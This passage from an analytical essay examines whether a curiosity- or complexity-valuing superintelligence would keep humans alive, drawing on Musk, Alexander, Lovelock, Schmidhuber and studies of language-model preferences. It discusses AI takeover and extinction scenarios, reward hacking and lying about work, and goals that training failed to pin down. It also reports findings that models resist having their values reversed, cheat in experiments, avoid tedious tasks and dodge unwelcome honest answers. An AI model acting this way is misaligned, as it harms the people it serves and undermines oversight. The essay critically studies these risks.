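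The rival in the story is also a superintelligence, and the paperclip-maker could learn more about superintelligences by examining itself, or by building others and having them compete, than by studying humans. And if a tiny chance of being useful is reason enough to preserve people, it is also reason to put those resources into telescopes, weapons or mathematics, any of which might decide the contest.

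A superintelligence might value information about humans because it could sell it to aliens, but that wouldn't require keeping humans alive. The most plausible way Yudkowsky and Soares know of for people to continue after such an AI takes over is as digital records, with a copy sold to some distant civilization, and they don't consider this a happy ending.

### Keeping the option open

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) asks a future superintelligence to keep humanity because it might need humans later. The letter, which Chakrabarti later revised and extended, points out that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers must expect to learn far more than it knows now. It might then discover a reason to want humans. The benefit of being able to act on such a discovery is called option value. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future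 AI* (2021) likewise advises against irreversible changes that the AI may regret.

However, Miller and colleagues admit that a superintelligence could perhaps bring people back after extinction. They say that this would probably take a lot of resources and that the people would trust it less afterwards.

Suppose that keeping humans for 1,000 years takes 1 unit of resources a year, and that there is a 1 percent chance that the AI will then find a use for them worth a million units. The expected benefit is 10,000 units and keeping them takes 1,000, so the AI should keep them. Now suppose that it could store a record of them using almost no resources and rebuild them from it using 50,000 units. If it kills everyone, there is a 1 percent chance that it will need to rebuild them, so it would use 500 units on average, which is less than the 1,000 needed to keep them alive. As the AI gets better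 at rebuilding people, it has less reason to keep the living ones. It also would not lose their trust, because people restored from a record made before the killing would not remember what it had done.

One reader answered the letter in the character of an AI that wants only to make squiggles. This AI would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure about them, because that would take comparatively few resources. But its top priority would be finding the best strategy, and it would eventually succeed. "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long," the reader wrote. This seems right, because the AI would have no reason to keep an option open once nothing it could learn would change its mind.

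Humans might also be useful because they think differently. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* suggests that humans could detect an AI's blind spots, and Chakrabarti says that their way of handling information may complement the AI's own. But an AI that wanted a different kind of mind to check its thinking could build several with different designs. Chakrabarti also stresses how much of an AI's training data comes from people, and the more alike humans and the AI are, the less likely humans are to notice its mistakes.

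### How long study would go on paying

Suppose that studying humans is worth 100 units to an AI in the first year, that the yearly benefit halves every century as less remains to be learned, and that sparing them costs 1 unit a year. After t years, the yearly benefit is

100 × 2^(−t/100)

This falls to 1 when t = 100 × log₂ 100, which is about 664 years. By then the AI has gained roughly 14,300 units and given up 664, so sparing humans has left it far better off. But from then on it loses by sparing them.

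The result depends much more on some assumptions than on others:

| Change to the assumptions | When sparing humans stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | After about 660 years |
| Sparing humans costs a thousandth as much | After about 1,660 years |
| The benefit halves every 10 years | After about 66 years |
| Humans also produce novelty worth 0.5 units a year | After about 760 years |
| Humans also produce novelty worth 2 units a year | Never |
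| The novelty is worth 2 units a year at first and halves every 1,000 years | After about 1,080 years |

Each halving of the resources needed to keep humans extends their survival by one century, so a thousandfold reduction adds only about a thousand years. A steady supply of novelty from humans would save them permanently if it were worth more than the resources they use. Otherwise, it would only delay the point at which they are no longer worth keeping.

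People keep producing new songs, laws and machines, but an AI that learned how people come up with things would find each new one less informative, much as somebody who has heard 500 pop songs can often guess how the 501st will go. In that case, the last row is closer to the truth than the row above it.

A defender can answer that people also change how they invent. Nobody in 1400 could have guessed what printing and computers would lead to, so the supply of novelty might even grow. This is a fair reply, but the argument makes an exception for self-preservation, so the AI would spare humans only if they were no threat to it. People who could go on surprising a superintelligence for thousands of years might well be a threat.

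Whether an AI would gain by sparing humans also depends on what else it could do with the same resources. If those resources could support another study worth 3 units a year, the AI would lose by keeping humans whose novelty was worth 2 units a year, even if they never ran out of ideas.

### Life as a cooling system

Living things could also be useful to an AI for what they do, even if it has nothing to learn from them. The British scientist James Lovelock argued in his 2019 book *Novacene* that intelligent machines would keep the biosphere because it keeps the planet cool. Lovelock was famous for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its surroundings on Earth form a single self-regulating system.

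The sun has grown brighter since life began, and living things have helped to keep the Earth habitable by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock gives the example of the chalk cliffs at Beachy Head in Sussex, which are made of the shells of tiny sea creatures and store carbon that would otherwise warm the planet. The Earth's average temperature is now about 15°C. He thought that if it reached 47°C, the planet would start changing irreversibly into something like Venus, and that even silicon-based intelligence could not cope with the conditions.

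The argument works only if machines cannot cool the Earth themselves. An account of the book in the NZ Herald includes the premise that organic life can maintain Gaia but silicon life alone could not. Yet according to Powell, Lovelock also thought machines might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors to reflect the sun's heat. A superintelligence that could do that would need forests much less.

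Lovelock did not expect the arrangement to be permanent. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an article adapted from the book, he says that machines will need humans and the rest of the organic world "initially at least". Powell quotes his prediction that "organic Gaia will probably die" once machines remake the Earth to suit themselves, perhaps by replacing green plants with silicon ones that generate electricity.

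The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* takes his argument to mean that machines would have an incentive to conserve humans. But trees and plankton do most of the cooling. Lovelock told Science Focus that humans' function is more one of intelligence than of metabolism, and a superintelligence would already have plenty of intelligence. He also blamed burning fossil fuels for about half of the rise in carbon dioxide since the last ice age. A machine that wanted only a cool planet might look after the plankton and shut down the power stations, even if that harmed the people who depended on them.

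## Whether training can give an AI these values

An AI that keeps people because they are useful has a reason to stop once they are no longer useful, a reason it would lack if it valued life or novelty for its own sake. Intelligence alone seems unlikely to produce such a value, but the way people make AIs might.

One hope is that an AI would pick up these values from its training text. A language model learns by predicting what people have written, and much of that writing comes from people who love gardens, dogs, new music and each other, so the model might come to share some of their tastes. The other hope is that developers could train the values in by rewarding an AI for being curious or for looking after living things, whatever it had learned from the text.

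The first hope may fail because a model can predict what a rose-grower would write about greenfly without caring about roses. People who love nature have still drained most of the marshes near their towns, so an AI that loved life only as much as people do might cause similar damage. The AI could also inherit people's concern for each other. That would protect humans much better, but the protection would not come from valuing complexity.

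### Musk's plan for Grok

Musk relies on the second hope. In 2023 he gave two reasons for training an AI to be curious instead of moral. The first was that someone would have to decide whose morality to use. The second was that an AI that has learned what is good has also learned what is bad, so a small error might turn it into the opposite of what its makers wanted.

Scott Alexander quotes both reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He has some sympathy with the first, but replies to the second that an AI trained to be curious could likewise end up valuing the opposite, and would then prefer boring moon rocks to people.

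In the February 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, Patel asked Musk how he would keep Grok, xAI's chatbot, truth-seeking as it got smarter. Musk said its axioms should be as close to true as possible and should not contradict each other, and its conclusions should follow from them with the right probability. He also called reality "the best verifier" and expects to train future versions by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, with rewards based on physical tests. If the AI designs a rocket engine, for example, somebody can build it and see whether it works.

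Patel objected that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk answered that people already fool each other all the time. When Patel pressed him on how xAI would stop a system from cheating to earn its reward, he said the company was working on ways to look inside the AI. He wants a tool like the debuggers programmers use, which would trace a mistake or attempted deception to the stage of training that caused it, and to single neurons if necessary.

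This is a reasonable plan for making an AI that is good at engineering, but it is much less clear how it would make one that cares what happens to people. An engine test rewards an AI for understanding combustion, and an AI that found humans dull would pass it just as easily. The debugger could help, but only if the engineers knew what a fondness for humanity looks like inside a neural network and checked for it. The only step Musk mentioned that directly concerns people is telling Grok to remember who its "daddy" is and not to forget to "expand human consciousness".

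### How xAI trains Grok and how Grok has behaved

Musk's public statements about Grok's training describe a fairly standard process. In a November 2026 update on Grok 4.8, quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, he said the model had finished pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. His engineers had then done a lot of work cleaning the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The model was now in reinforcement learning, and its test scores were starting to rise. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) adds that he gave no scores that others could check.

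Nothing in the update concerns curiosity. xAI may still reward it, since a short post about software would probably not list every reward. But xAI has a commercial reason to train for something else. In February Musk said he would be surprised if the year ended before anyone had built an AI that could do whatever a person at a computer can do. A company that sells such an AI has to train it to do what customers ask, including dull tasks.

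Grok's best-documented failure was of this kind. Anirban's *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (2026) recounts that in late 2025 users found they could tag Grok on X and have it sexualize photographs of real women and children. In January 2026 the British media regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general each opened an investigation into X, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings. X has since limited image editing to paying subscribers, and says it blocks edits that put real people in swimwear or underwear where local law forbids them. Three teenagers sued xAI in March. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), New Mexico has also sued Musk and his companies, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the company ignored warnings from its staff. The courts have not ruled on the allegations.

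Grok's behaviour shows that a company with a mission to understand the universe can release a product that acts in ways unrelated to that mission. Musk's argument depends on the mission governing what the system does. The case doesn't show that a curious AI would be cruel, because Grok was doing what users had asked and not following an interest of its own.

### What a reward leaves undecided

Alexander argues that even if xAI rewarded Grok for curiosity, the company still wouldn't know what goal Grok had learned. A reward marks certain actions as good, but many different goals would have led to the same actions, and the AI may have acquired any of them.

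He imagines an AI that wants to be certain about the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the atoms that humans find interesting. It uncovers hidden Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune. It passes every test of curiosity, and its makers conclude that it loves discovery. Once it is powerful enough, it may see that an empty solar system would be the easiest to be certain about.

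A small calculation shows why the tests would not reveal this. Say the solar system holds 1,000 objects and the AI lacks 10 bits of information about each, so that 10,000 bits are unknown to it. It might have either of two goals:

- to learn as many bits as possible
- to leave as few bits unknown as possible

During training, the AI can only study objects. If it studies 100 of the 1,000 objects, it learns 1,000 bits and leaves 9,000 unknown. If it studies 200, it learns 2,000 and leaves 8,000. The goal of learning as much as possible and the goal of leaving as little unknown as possible rank every available action in the same order, so no pattern of rewards for studying objects can distinguish them. Later the AI becomes able to remove objects from the solar system. Removing all 1,000 would teach it nothing and leave nothing unknown, which makes it useless for the first goal but the best possible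 action for the second.

Alexander also suggests that an AI might be curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It would behave well in training but might later forbid people to have children, because children would make the world harder to know. Or it might have learned a mathematical definition of complexity under which random noise scores higher than people.

More varied tests would rule out some of these goals, but developers can only test an AI on actions it can take while they can still correct it. They can't safely test whether it would empty the solar system if it had the power to.

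The best reply is that a language model learns about curiosity from its training text as well as from rewards. That text includes thousands of descriptions of curious people, hardly any of whom wanted to abolish the things they were curious about. Rewards may only have to point the model towards a concept it already has, much as a new employee who sees a colleague praised for "initiative" knows roughly what the boss means. Alexander himself thinks language models are surprisingly well suited to a similar approach. He would eventually like to tell an AI to follow the concept of morality in human literature, improved as people would improve it if they were smarter and more honest with themselves. But he says developers should not start there, because they would get it wrong.

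The reply makes the strangest goals less likely, but an AI can still understand a human idea perfectly without having it as a goal.

### Telling a curious AI to stop

Alexander also argues that a developer who is unsure should train an AI to follow orders first. If Musk had an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be as curious as possible. If it then started cutting people open to see how they worked, he could tell it to stop, and it would. If he had made it curious from the start, he would have no such control, because it would weigh his request against everything it could learn by carrying on.

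The order of the two steps matters because goal preservation could make a curious AI's first goal permanent.

Obedience has practical advantages too. An AI that follows orders is useful now, so developers can practise on weak versions and fix what goes wrong before they have a strong one. They could also ask a slightly superhuman AI to help them make its successors safe. A maximally curious AI might find insects more interesting than that task, or find it just as interesting to make future AIs unsafe.

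Musk could answer that the control Alexander wants is impossible, since he doesn't believe humans will stay in charge of anything vastly more intelligent than they are. He might also ask who would give the AI its orders. Alexander appreciates that Musk doesn't want to be a dictator, but points out that Musk would be choosing the AI's goal either way, and that if he chose curiosity, he couldn't change it later.

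Alexander's first objection also applies to his own case, which weakens it. An AI rewarded for following orders may have learned to do as people say, or to do whatever stops them complaining, and the difference might show only once it could silence them. He concedes that working out what an AI has learned is no worse a problem for Musk than for anyone else. Even so, an imperfectly obedient AI will probably obey some orders to stop, while a perfectly curious one has no reason to obey any.

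### What models choose when someone asks

Researchers have begun to measure what language models already prefer, in the sense of what they tend to choose, whether or not they feel anything.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world each would prefer, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistency, and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

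P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x scores 1, y scores 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Such scores fitted the answers of larger models better. Large models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The largest did so in fewer than 1 percent of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their own highest score more than 60 percent of the time.

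These models seem to have something like values, including some that nobody would have chosen. From GPT-4o's answers, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. A model that had simply absorbed a general love of life would have no reason to value a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one.

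To work out these exchange rates, they fitted curves of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives or other goods. On a curve like this every halving costs the same amount, a ln 2. Going from eight billion people to four billion would be no worse than going from two people to one. The curve is a summary of answers to short questions, and it may not hold for numbers so far apart. But if a powerful AI did value people like this, it would care a lot about keeping some humans and rather little about how many.

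The paper also gives some support to the hope that training can give an AI chosen values. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens from American census data and trained a model to give the answers the assembly would have given. The model's political bias fell, including on questions that were not in the training. This is some evidence against Alexander's view, since the model learned something broader than a list of answers, but the test only gave the model new questions, not new powers.

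Another of their results supports his worry about redirecting an AI. They measured how much a model liked hypothetical futures in which its own preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean present models actively resist changes to their values.

### Dull work and hard work

A model can say it would like something, such as a parrot, without having to act on that preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models from ten companies carry out their choices. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Three jobs were tedious (converting temperatures, alphabetizing words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors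 and joke meanings for acronyms). Most pairs ranged from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160.

Models usually chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious than when it was not, with the amount of output held equal. The gap was wider in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and a standard index of intelligence was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that do not reason, though with so few models the second figure could be due to chance. *Social Priors* (2026), a later paper that borrows the method, calls this dislike of tedium the largest known preference in research of this kind.

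The models seem to avoid mechanical work more than repetition, since they avoided writing 160 crossword clues less, though that is repetitive too. They may even be avoiding mistakes, because any of 160 conversions can be plainly wrong, while nobody can prove that a metaphor is incorrect. Companies probably didn't intend this preference, as they would surely rather sell models that accept tedious work, but it isn't clear evidence of a love of novelty. To test for that, one would have to vary what a model had already done and see whether it then chose something different.

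In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but Wang and colleagues added 20 that they had worked out backwards from what models write when left to themselves. Nearly every model liked these added questions best, and they tend to invite reflection on abstract subjects. Explanations of concepts and technical troubleshooting came next, while requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. Models also slightly disliked questions tied to a particular culture. If this is a taste for interesting things, it leans towards ideas and away from the details of how particular people live. Musk's argument works only if an AI finds those details interesting.

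All 20 models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale that chess players use for ratings, which means that a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven against an otherwise similar one. One of the 20 was Grok 4.1. Musk considers truth-seeking essential to his plan, and at least in this setting his company's model shared the usual reluctance to tell people what they don't want to hear. (The models themselves judged which questions were awkward, and they often disagreed.)

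Models differed more when they had free time and some tools. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that produces intricate moving patterns. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A defender of the inheritance hope could fairly cite this as a taste for complexity that nobody set out to train. When the models could only write, though, a classifier model labeled 336 of their 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. The essays showed little variety, although a human writer who couldn't remember her earlier essays might also repeat herself.

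Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, includes a section on which tasks the model prefers. According to *Task Preferences*, a page of notes on the card, Anthropic compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. Across its models, the best predictors of preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested, and it favoured complex tasks that left it free to explore. A companion page, *Overview*, lists ethical dilemmas, introspection and inventing fictional worlds among its favourites. The two pages differ on whether it was the first model with a clear preference for difficulty or for independence. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8 did.

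This is the closest thing to a measured preference for complexity, but it is a preference about work. An AI could prefer complex work without wanting a more complex world, just as a surgeon may enjoy complicated operations without wanting more people to need them.

### Choosing between people and animals

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested something closer to the love of life. It gave language models a questionnaire about prejudice against animals, and most scored as less prejudiced than people do. Their scores ran from 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick. But when the models had to choose directly between saving humans and saving animals, they favoured humans more strongly than human adults do, and far more strongly than children do.

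People who hope that AI will spare humanity should find the second result more encouraging than the first. An AI that weighed all animals equally might count farms and cities against humanity, because there would be many more animals without them. But the paper warns that a model might choose humans because it assumes they have greater mental capacities, not because they are human. A superintelligence that ranked lives by mental capacity would rank its own above any human's.

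The two results also show how far an answer about attitudes can be from a choice, even when both are only words.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

If models' values grow more similar as the models improve, a superintelligence's values might be partly predictable. Mazeika and colleagues compared different models' scores for the 500 outcomes and found that the more capable two models were, the more similar their scores were.

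The models learned from much the same text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is why their values converged. To show that intelligence itself was responsible, somebody would have to train capable models on very different material, perhaps on writing by people with no interest in nature or discovery, and find that their values still converged.

Wang and colleagues found less agreement when models had to act. They ranked each model's preferences and measured how well the rankings matched, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A typical pair of models scored about 0.79 on types of question but only 0.5 to 0.6 on types of professional work, and a few pairs scored around zero. Models tended to agree with others of similar capability, so preferences may change as models improve. Wang and colleagues also cite Huang and others (2026), who found that different models describe nearly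 identical values but often don't act on them.

### From present models to a superintelligence

The trend towards consistency is the best reason to take these measurements seriously. If values become more definite as models scale up, a superintelligence will probably have values, and they may develop from the ones that models have now.

But a model's answers also depend on its training. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards a written constitution that describes how it wants them to behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the concern the model raises most often about its own situation is that its self-reports may be unreliable. The model also often notes that it may answer positively only because it was trained to. A questionnaire would not distinguish a model that is fond of humanity from one that has only learned to sound fond of it.

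Making models act on their choices helps, but the experiments are still small and odd. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models could read letters and earn coins, and researchers tested whether they would give up coins for letters they liked. Some models refused or found ways to cheat, and the paper presents its results only as a proof of concept. Wang and colleagues mention another attempt, in which researchers offered models things they preferred in return for better work and found no reliable effect. A preference too weak to make a model try harder may not do much to protect anyone.

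Above all, these studies have given models only ordinary choices. None gives a model the power to empty the solar system, so Alexander's two kinds of curious AI would answer every question in them the same way.

### How to test for a love of complexity

None of these studies directly tests whether a model values complexity in the world for its own sake. A direct test would have to offer the model complexity that is of no use to anyone. For instance, researchers could let a model keep one of three files of the same size. The first would be blank, the second would contain random noise, and the third would contain a pattern built up by a simple rule over a billion steps. They would tell the model that nobody, including the model, will ever open the file it keeps.

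A model that consistently kept the static would value something like Kolmogorov complexity, and one that kept the pattern might value logical depth. The researchers would need to avoid words such as "rich" and "intricate", which people use as praise, or they might only be measuring how the model responds to those words. They could also test how strong the preference is by requiring the model to sort 160 words alphabetically to save the pattern. Showing it the same pattern many times beforehand would distinguish a preference for complexity from one for novelty.

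Repeating the test on a model straight after pretraining, and again after fine-tuning, would help to show whether the preference came from human writing or from the developer. Wang and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to earlier versions of the models. Adding people to the options would also be useful, for example by asking the model to choose between an intricate coral reef and a dull village.

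## Whether an interested AI would keep humans, and in what condition

Suppose that training works, and a superintelligence wants the world to contain complex, living or interesting things. The argument still depends on its second premise, that humans have an exceptional amount of what the AI values, and its third, that an AI with this value would keep humans alive and well.

### More interesting than what?

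When Musk says that humanity is interesting, he compares it with an empty planet. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes him as saying in 2023 that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". In February 2026 he told Patel on Cheeky Pint that he loves Mars but finds it "kind of boring", because it is a bunch of rocks.

Being more interesting than rocks would not be enough to protect humanity. A superintelligence that valued interestingness could take either apart and build something else, so it would compare humanity with everything it could make from the same matter. It might find some of those things more interesting than people.

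Suppose the AI considers a million designs for the matter now in human bodies and cities, and humanity is more interesting than 99.9 percent of them. About 1,000 designs would still be more interesting than humanity, and any one of them would give the AI a reason to replace us.

If the AI picked designs at random, and each had a probability q of beating humanity, the chance that none of N designs did so would be

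(1 − q)^N

If q, the chance that a randomly chosen design beats humanity, is 0.001, humanity has a 99 percent chance of beating ten designs. The chance falls to 37 percent against 1,000 designs and about one in 22,000 against 10,000. To have an even chance against a million, humanity would need to beat all but about one in 1.4 million possible designs. A superintelligence would also do better than picking at random, because it could look for designs likely to win and then improve them.

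Musk told Patel that getting rid of humanity would yield only a few more robots, all much alike. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his thezvi post on the interview, asks why they would have to be alike. An AI that cared about differences could make its robots different. Musk is right that human bodies contain very little of the matter an AI could use. That affects how much an AI would give up by sparing people, but it doesn't make people more interesting.

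### Symmetry and lizards

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that words like "truth" and "beauty" make this difficulty easy to miss because they sound pleasant. They therefore use a duller example, an AI that loves symmetry. Such an AI could get more symmetry by replacing people than by keeping them, even though people have matching left and right sides and make huge numbers of car wheels. The atoms in a person could form a much more symmetrical object, and those in a civilization could form factories that only make symmetrical things.

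Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose the AI has a peculiar notion of symmetry by which humans are amazing specimens. This still wouldn't protect anyone now alive. Some people are more symmetrical than others, so the AI could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer new people who were even more symmetrical. It would also have no reason to let them wander about when it could store them using few resources and fit more of them in.

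Their evidence for this last step is the egg industry. Hens are the most efficient way people have to make eggs, so there are enormous numbers of hens, many in miserable conditions. Farmers have replaced the hens of a thousand years ago with breeds that lay faster, and some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Animals may also stop being useful in this way. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect there would be many fewer cows if people were better at rearranging atoms.

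Some people press farms to treat chickens better because they care about chickens. A sick hen lays fewer eggs, so a farmer who wants only eggs also has some reason to look after her, but only in ways that get him more eggs.

The symmetry example makes the objection look a little easier than it is. A ball bearing is more symmetrical than any person, but nobody has yet seen anything more interesting than human civilization. A defender can also narrow the valued property until humans fit it best, for example to intelligent life that evolved on a wet planet, tells stories and mourns its dead. Each extra condition rules out some alternatives to humans, but it also makes the value more like a fondness for humans in particular. General curiosity is less likely to produce such a value, so developers would have to add it deliberately.

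Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people, and says he doesn't know. If they are not, the AI might kill everyone and make lizard-people instead. Even if humans are more interesting at first, he thinks lizard-people would start to sound better to the AI after it had studied human flourishing for a thousand years. Since interest depends on what the observer already knows, humans' rivals would have the advantage of being new, and the AI could replace humans without disliking them.

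### Why Schmidhuber expects AIs to lose interest and do no harm

In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber predicts that life will continue to fascinate some AIs, at least until they fully understand it, but that most will be drawn instead to what robots and software life could do in space. He similarly says in a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, that AIs will be very interested in people and in their own origins until they understand life and civilization, but that in the long run they will be much more interested in each other.

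This fits his theory that interest is compression progress. If he is right, an AI would find people interesting only while it was still discovering patterns that let it describe them in fewer bits. After that, it would lose interest in them, however complex they are.

He gives another reason in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the consulting firm BCG. He says most beings are mainly interested in beings like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Politicians, for example, are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He concludes that superintelligent AIs will pay attention to other superintelligent AIs, and not so much to "frogs and humans and ants".

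None of this worries him, because he expects most AIs to leave Earth. The biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, and suitably designed robots would do well in space, where people struggle to survive. He also thinks we should fear those who compete with us for the same goals, which is why people's worst enemies are other people. People are much smarter than ants and frogs but don't want to exterminate them, and there are still a great many of both. He doesn't expect AIs to farm people for energy either, as they do in the film *The Matrix*, because keeping a person alive takes far more than the roughly 30 watts a brain produces.

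Musk thinks people will be safe because the AI will want to keep watching them, whereas Schmidhuber thinks they will be safe because most AIs will stop watching and leave. Schmidhuber could be right even if no AI ever valued complexity, so his forecast doesn't support the argument that one would.

He may also underestimate the danger of neglect. Asked whether people could die out like the Neanderthals, he told The Hindu that they would not, but he conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species. Some of those species were frogs, and the people who cleared their forests had nothing against them and in most cases had probably never thought about them.

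Two parties can also come into conflict without sharing goals. A builder and a badger, for example, have almost no goals in common but may need the same hillside. Schmidhuber says in another interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, that AIs will have many different goals, often at least partly in conflict with those of humans, and that the survivors will define in hindsight which values were good. He also predicts in his 2017 essay that self-replicating robot factories will transform the solar system, and he doesn't say that they will leave the Earth intact.

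### Interest without care

Even if humans held an AI's attention for longer than Schmidhuber expects, that might not protect them. Alexander replies that fruit flies fascinate plenty of scientists, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

An AI could be curious about people without caring how well their lives go. It would then treat them in whatever way taught it the most. If two ways of treating them taught it the same amount, it would choose the one that used fewer resources. People's lives might improve as a result, but the AI would not be trying to improve them.

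Alexander lists several ways an AI that values interestingness might treat humans. It might find suffering more interesting than flourishing. It might find both interesting, and have half the people in the world flourish while the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might find it more interesting than either to keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens.

Dividing people in half is what a statistician would recommend. If n₁ people flourish, n₂ people suffer, and σ² is the variance within each group of whatever the AI is measuring, then its estimate of the difference between the groups has a variance of

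σ² (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For a fixed total number of people, the error in the measured difference between two groups is smallest when the groups are the same size. But a single experiment would not need the whole world. With 5,000 people in each group, the AI could measure the difference to within about 0.04 standard deviations, 19 times out of 20, and it would gain little by making four billion people suffer instead of 5,000. However, the AI would probably have more than one question, and eight billion people are enough for 800,000 such experiments at once.

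An AI interested in humans might make them happy for a while, as an experiment. Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally made colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

The AI might also be interested in parts of people that matter little to them. Alexander imagines that the way fingerprints form is the most complex thing about humans, and that their food culture is a boring result of having a few kinds of taste receptor. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and leave people unable to eat anything but sludge.

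A defender can answer that curiosity and kindness often go together, since naturalists who watch the same troop of monkeys for years tend to become fond of them. But people already have a capacity for sympathy that long acquaintance can bring out, and nobody knows whether a curious AI would have one. Even with human researchers, universities rely on ethics committees to stop some experiments that would be extremely informative. An AI could have a similar restraint, but it would have to come from a value other than curiosity. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, so long as it is not the whole plan for keeping people safe.

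Musk's idea that whoever runs a simulation would shut it down once it became dull fairly describes an interested spectator. On Cheeky Pint, he said that whoever is running this world also seems to like ironic outcomes. If a superintelligence watched humanity in the same way, people would have to entertain it to survive, and entertaining lives are not always pleasant. Soap opera villages have far more murders, fires and affairs than real ones because viewers would otherwise switch off. On thezvi, Mowshowitz similarly doubts that people would enjoy living in a world that an AI had optimized to be interesting to it, even if they survived the process.

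Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but have not been spreading chimpanzees. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to make protected zones for them instead. This is a fair example of a more intelligent species sparing a less intelligent one, but it is better evidence for care than for curiosity, since the reserves exist largely because some people want chimpanzees to survive. Medical researchers were also keenly interested in chimpanzees, because their bodies are so much like human ones, and for decades the researchers kept them in cages and infected them with hepatitis.

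When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilization. He suggested Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as the closest thing to a non-dystopian future. In the novels, machines vastly more intelligent than people keep them in great comfort, but Banks makes the machines fond of people as well as interested in them. Mowshowitz considers even the Culture fairly dystopian, because hardly anyone's life in it makes a difference and people reliably kill themselves before very long.

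### Keeping a record instead

Alexander doubts that leaving human society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. Many of the simulations could be crude, like the computer game SimCity, whose citizens have only preferences about traffic. He doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and he expects the AI wouldn't care.

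He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan every human and then vaporize the originals because they would be unnecessary and inconvenient. It would use the scans to learn the general principles of intelligent life, simulate a trillion other beings, lose interest in those too, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

An AI could want humanity preserved for its own sake, not just as data, and still be content with a record. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that cares about its own history, which they think is very unlikely. It might preserve human brains in amber, or keep a file describing how people's atoms were once arranged, as a relic of how the Earth used to be.

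An AI interested in humanity could think that records of us preserve what matters most, or that they preserve almost nothing if no people are left. People would disagree in the same way about a language whose last speaker has died. Linguists may have recorded its grammar, its stories and the way it sounded, but nobody uses it in everyday conversation any more.

Whether an AI would keep humans alive or only store detailed files describing them would depend on what it valued. A sufficiently detailed file has about the same Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth as the people it describes, because a program that can output their description can also output the file. An AI that valued either of these properties would therefore lose almost nothing by replacing everybody with files. An AI that valued life would lose a great deal, since a file doesn't repair itself or reproduce.

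An AI that kept only stored copies of people's minds would have to run them to see what those people would do next. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out that an AI would occasionally run emulations of humans in some controlled setting. Philosophers disagree about whether an exact copy of someone's mind, running on a computer, would be the same person or only someone who remembers being them.

### Life without people

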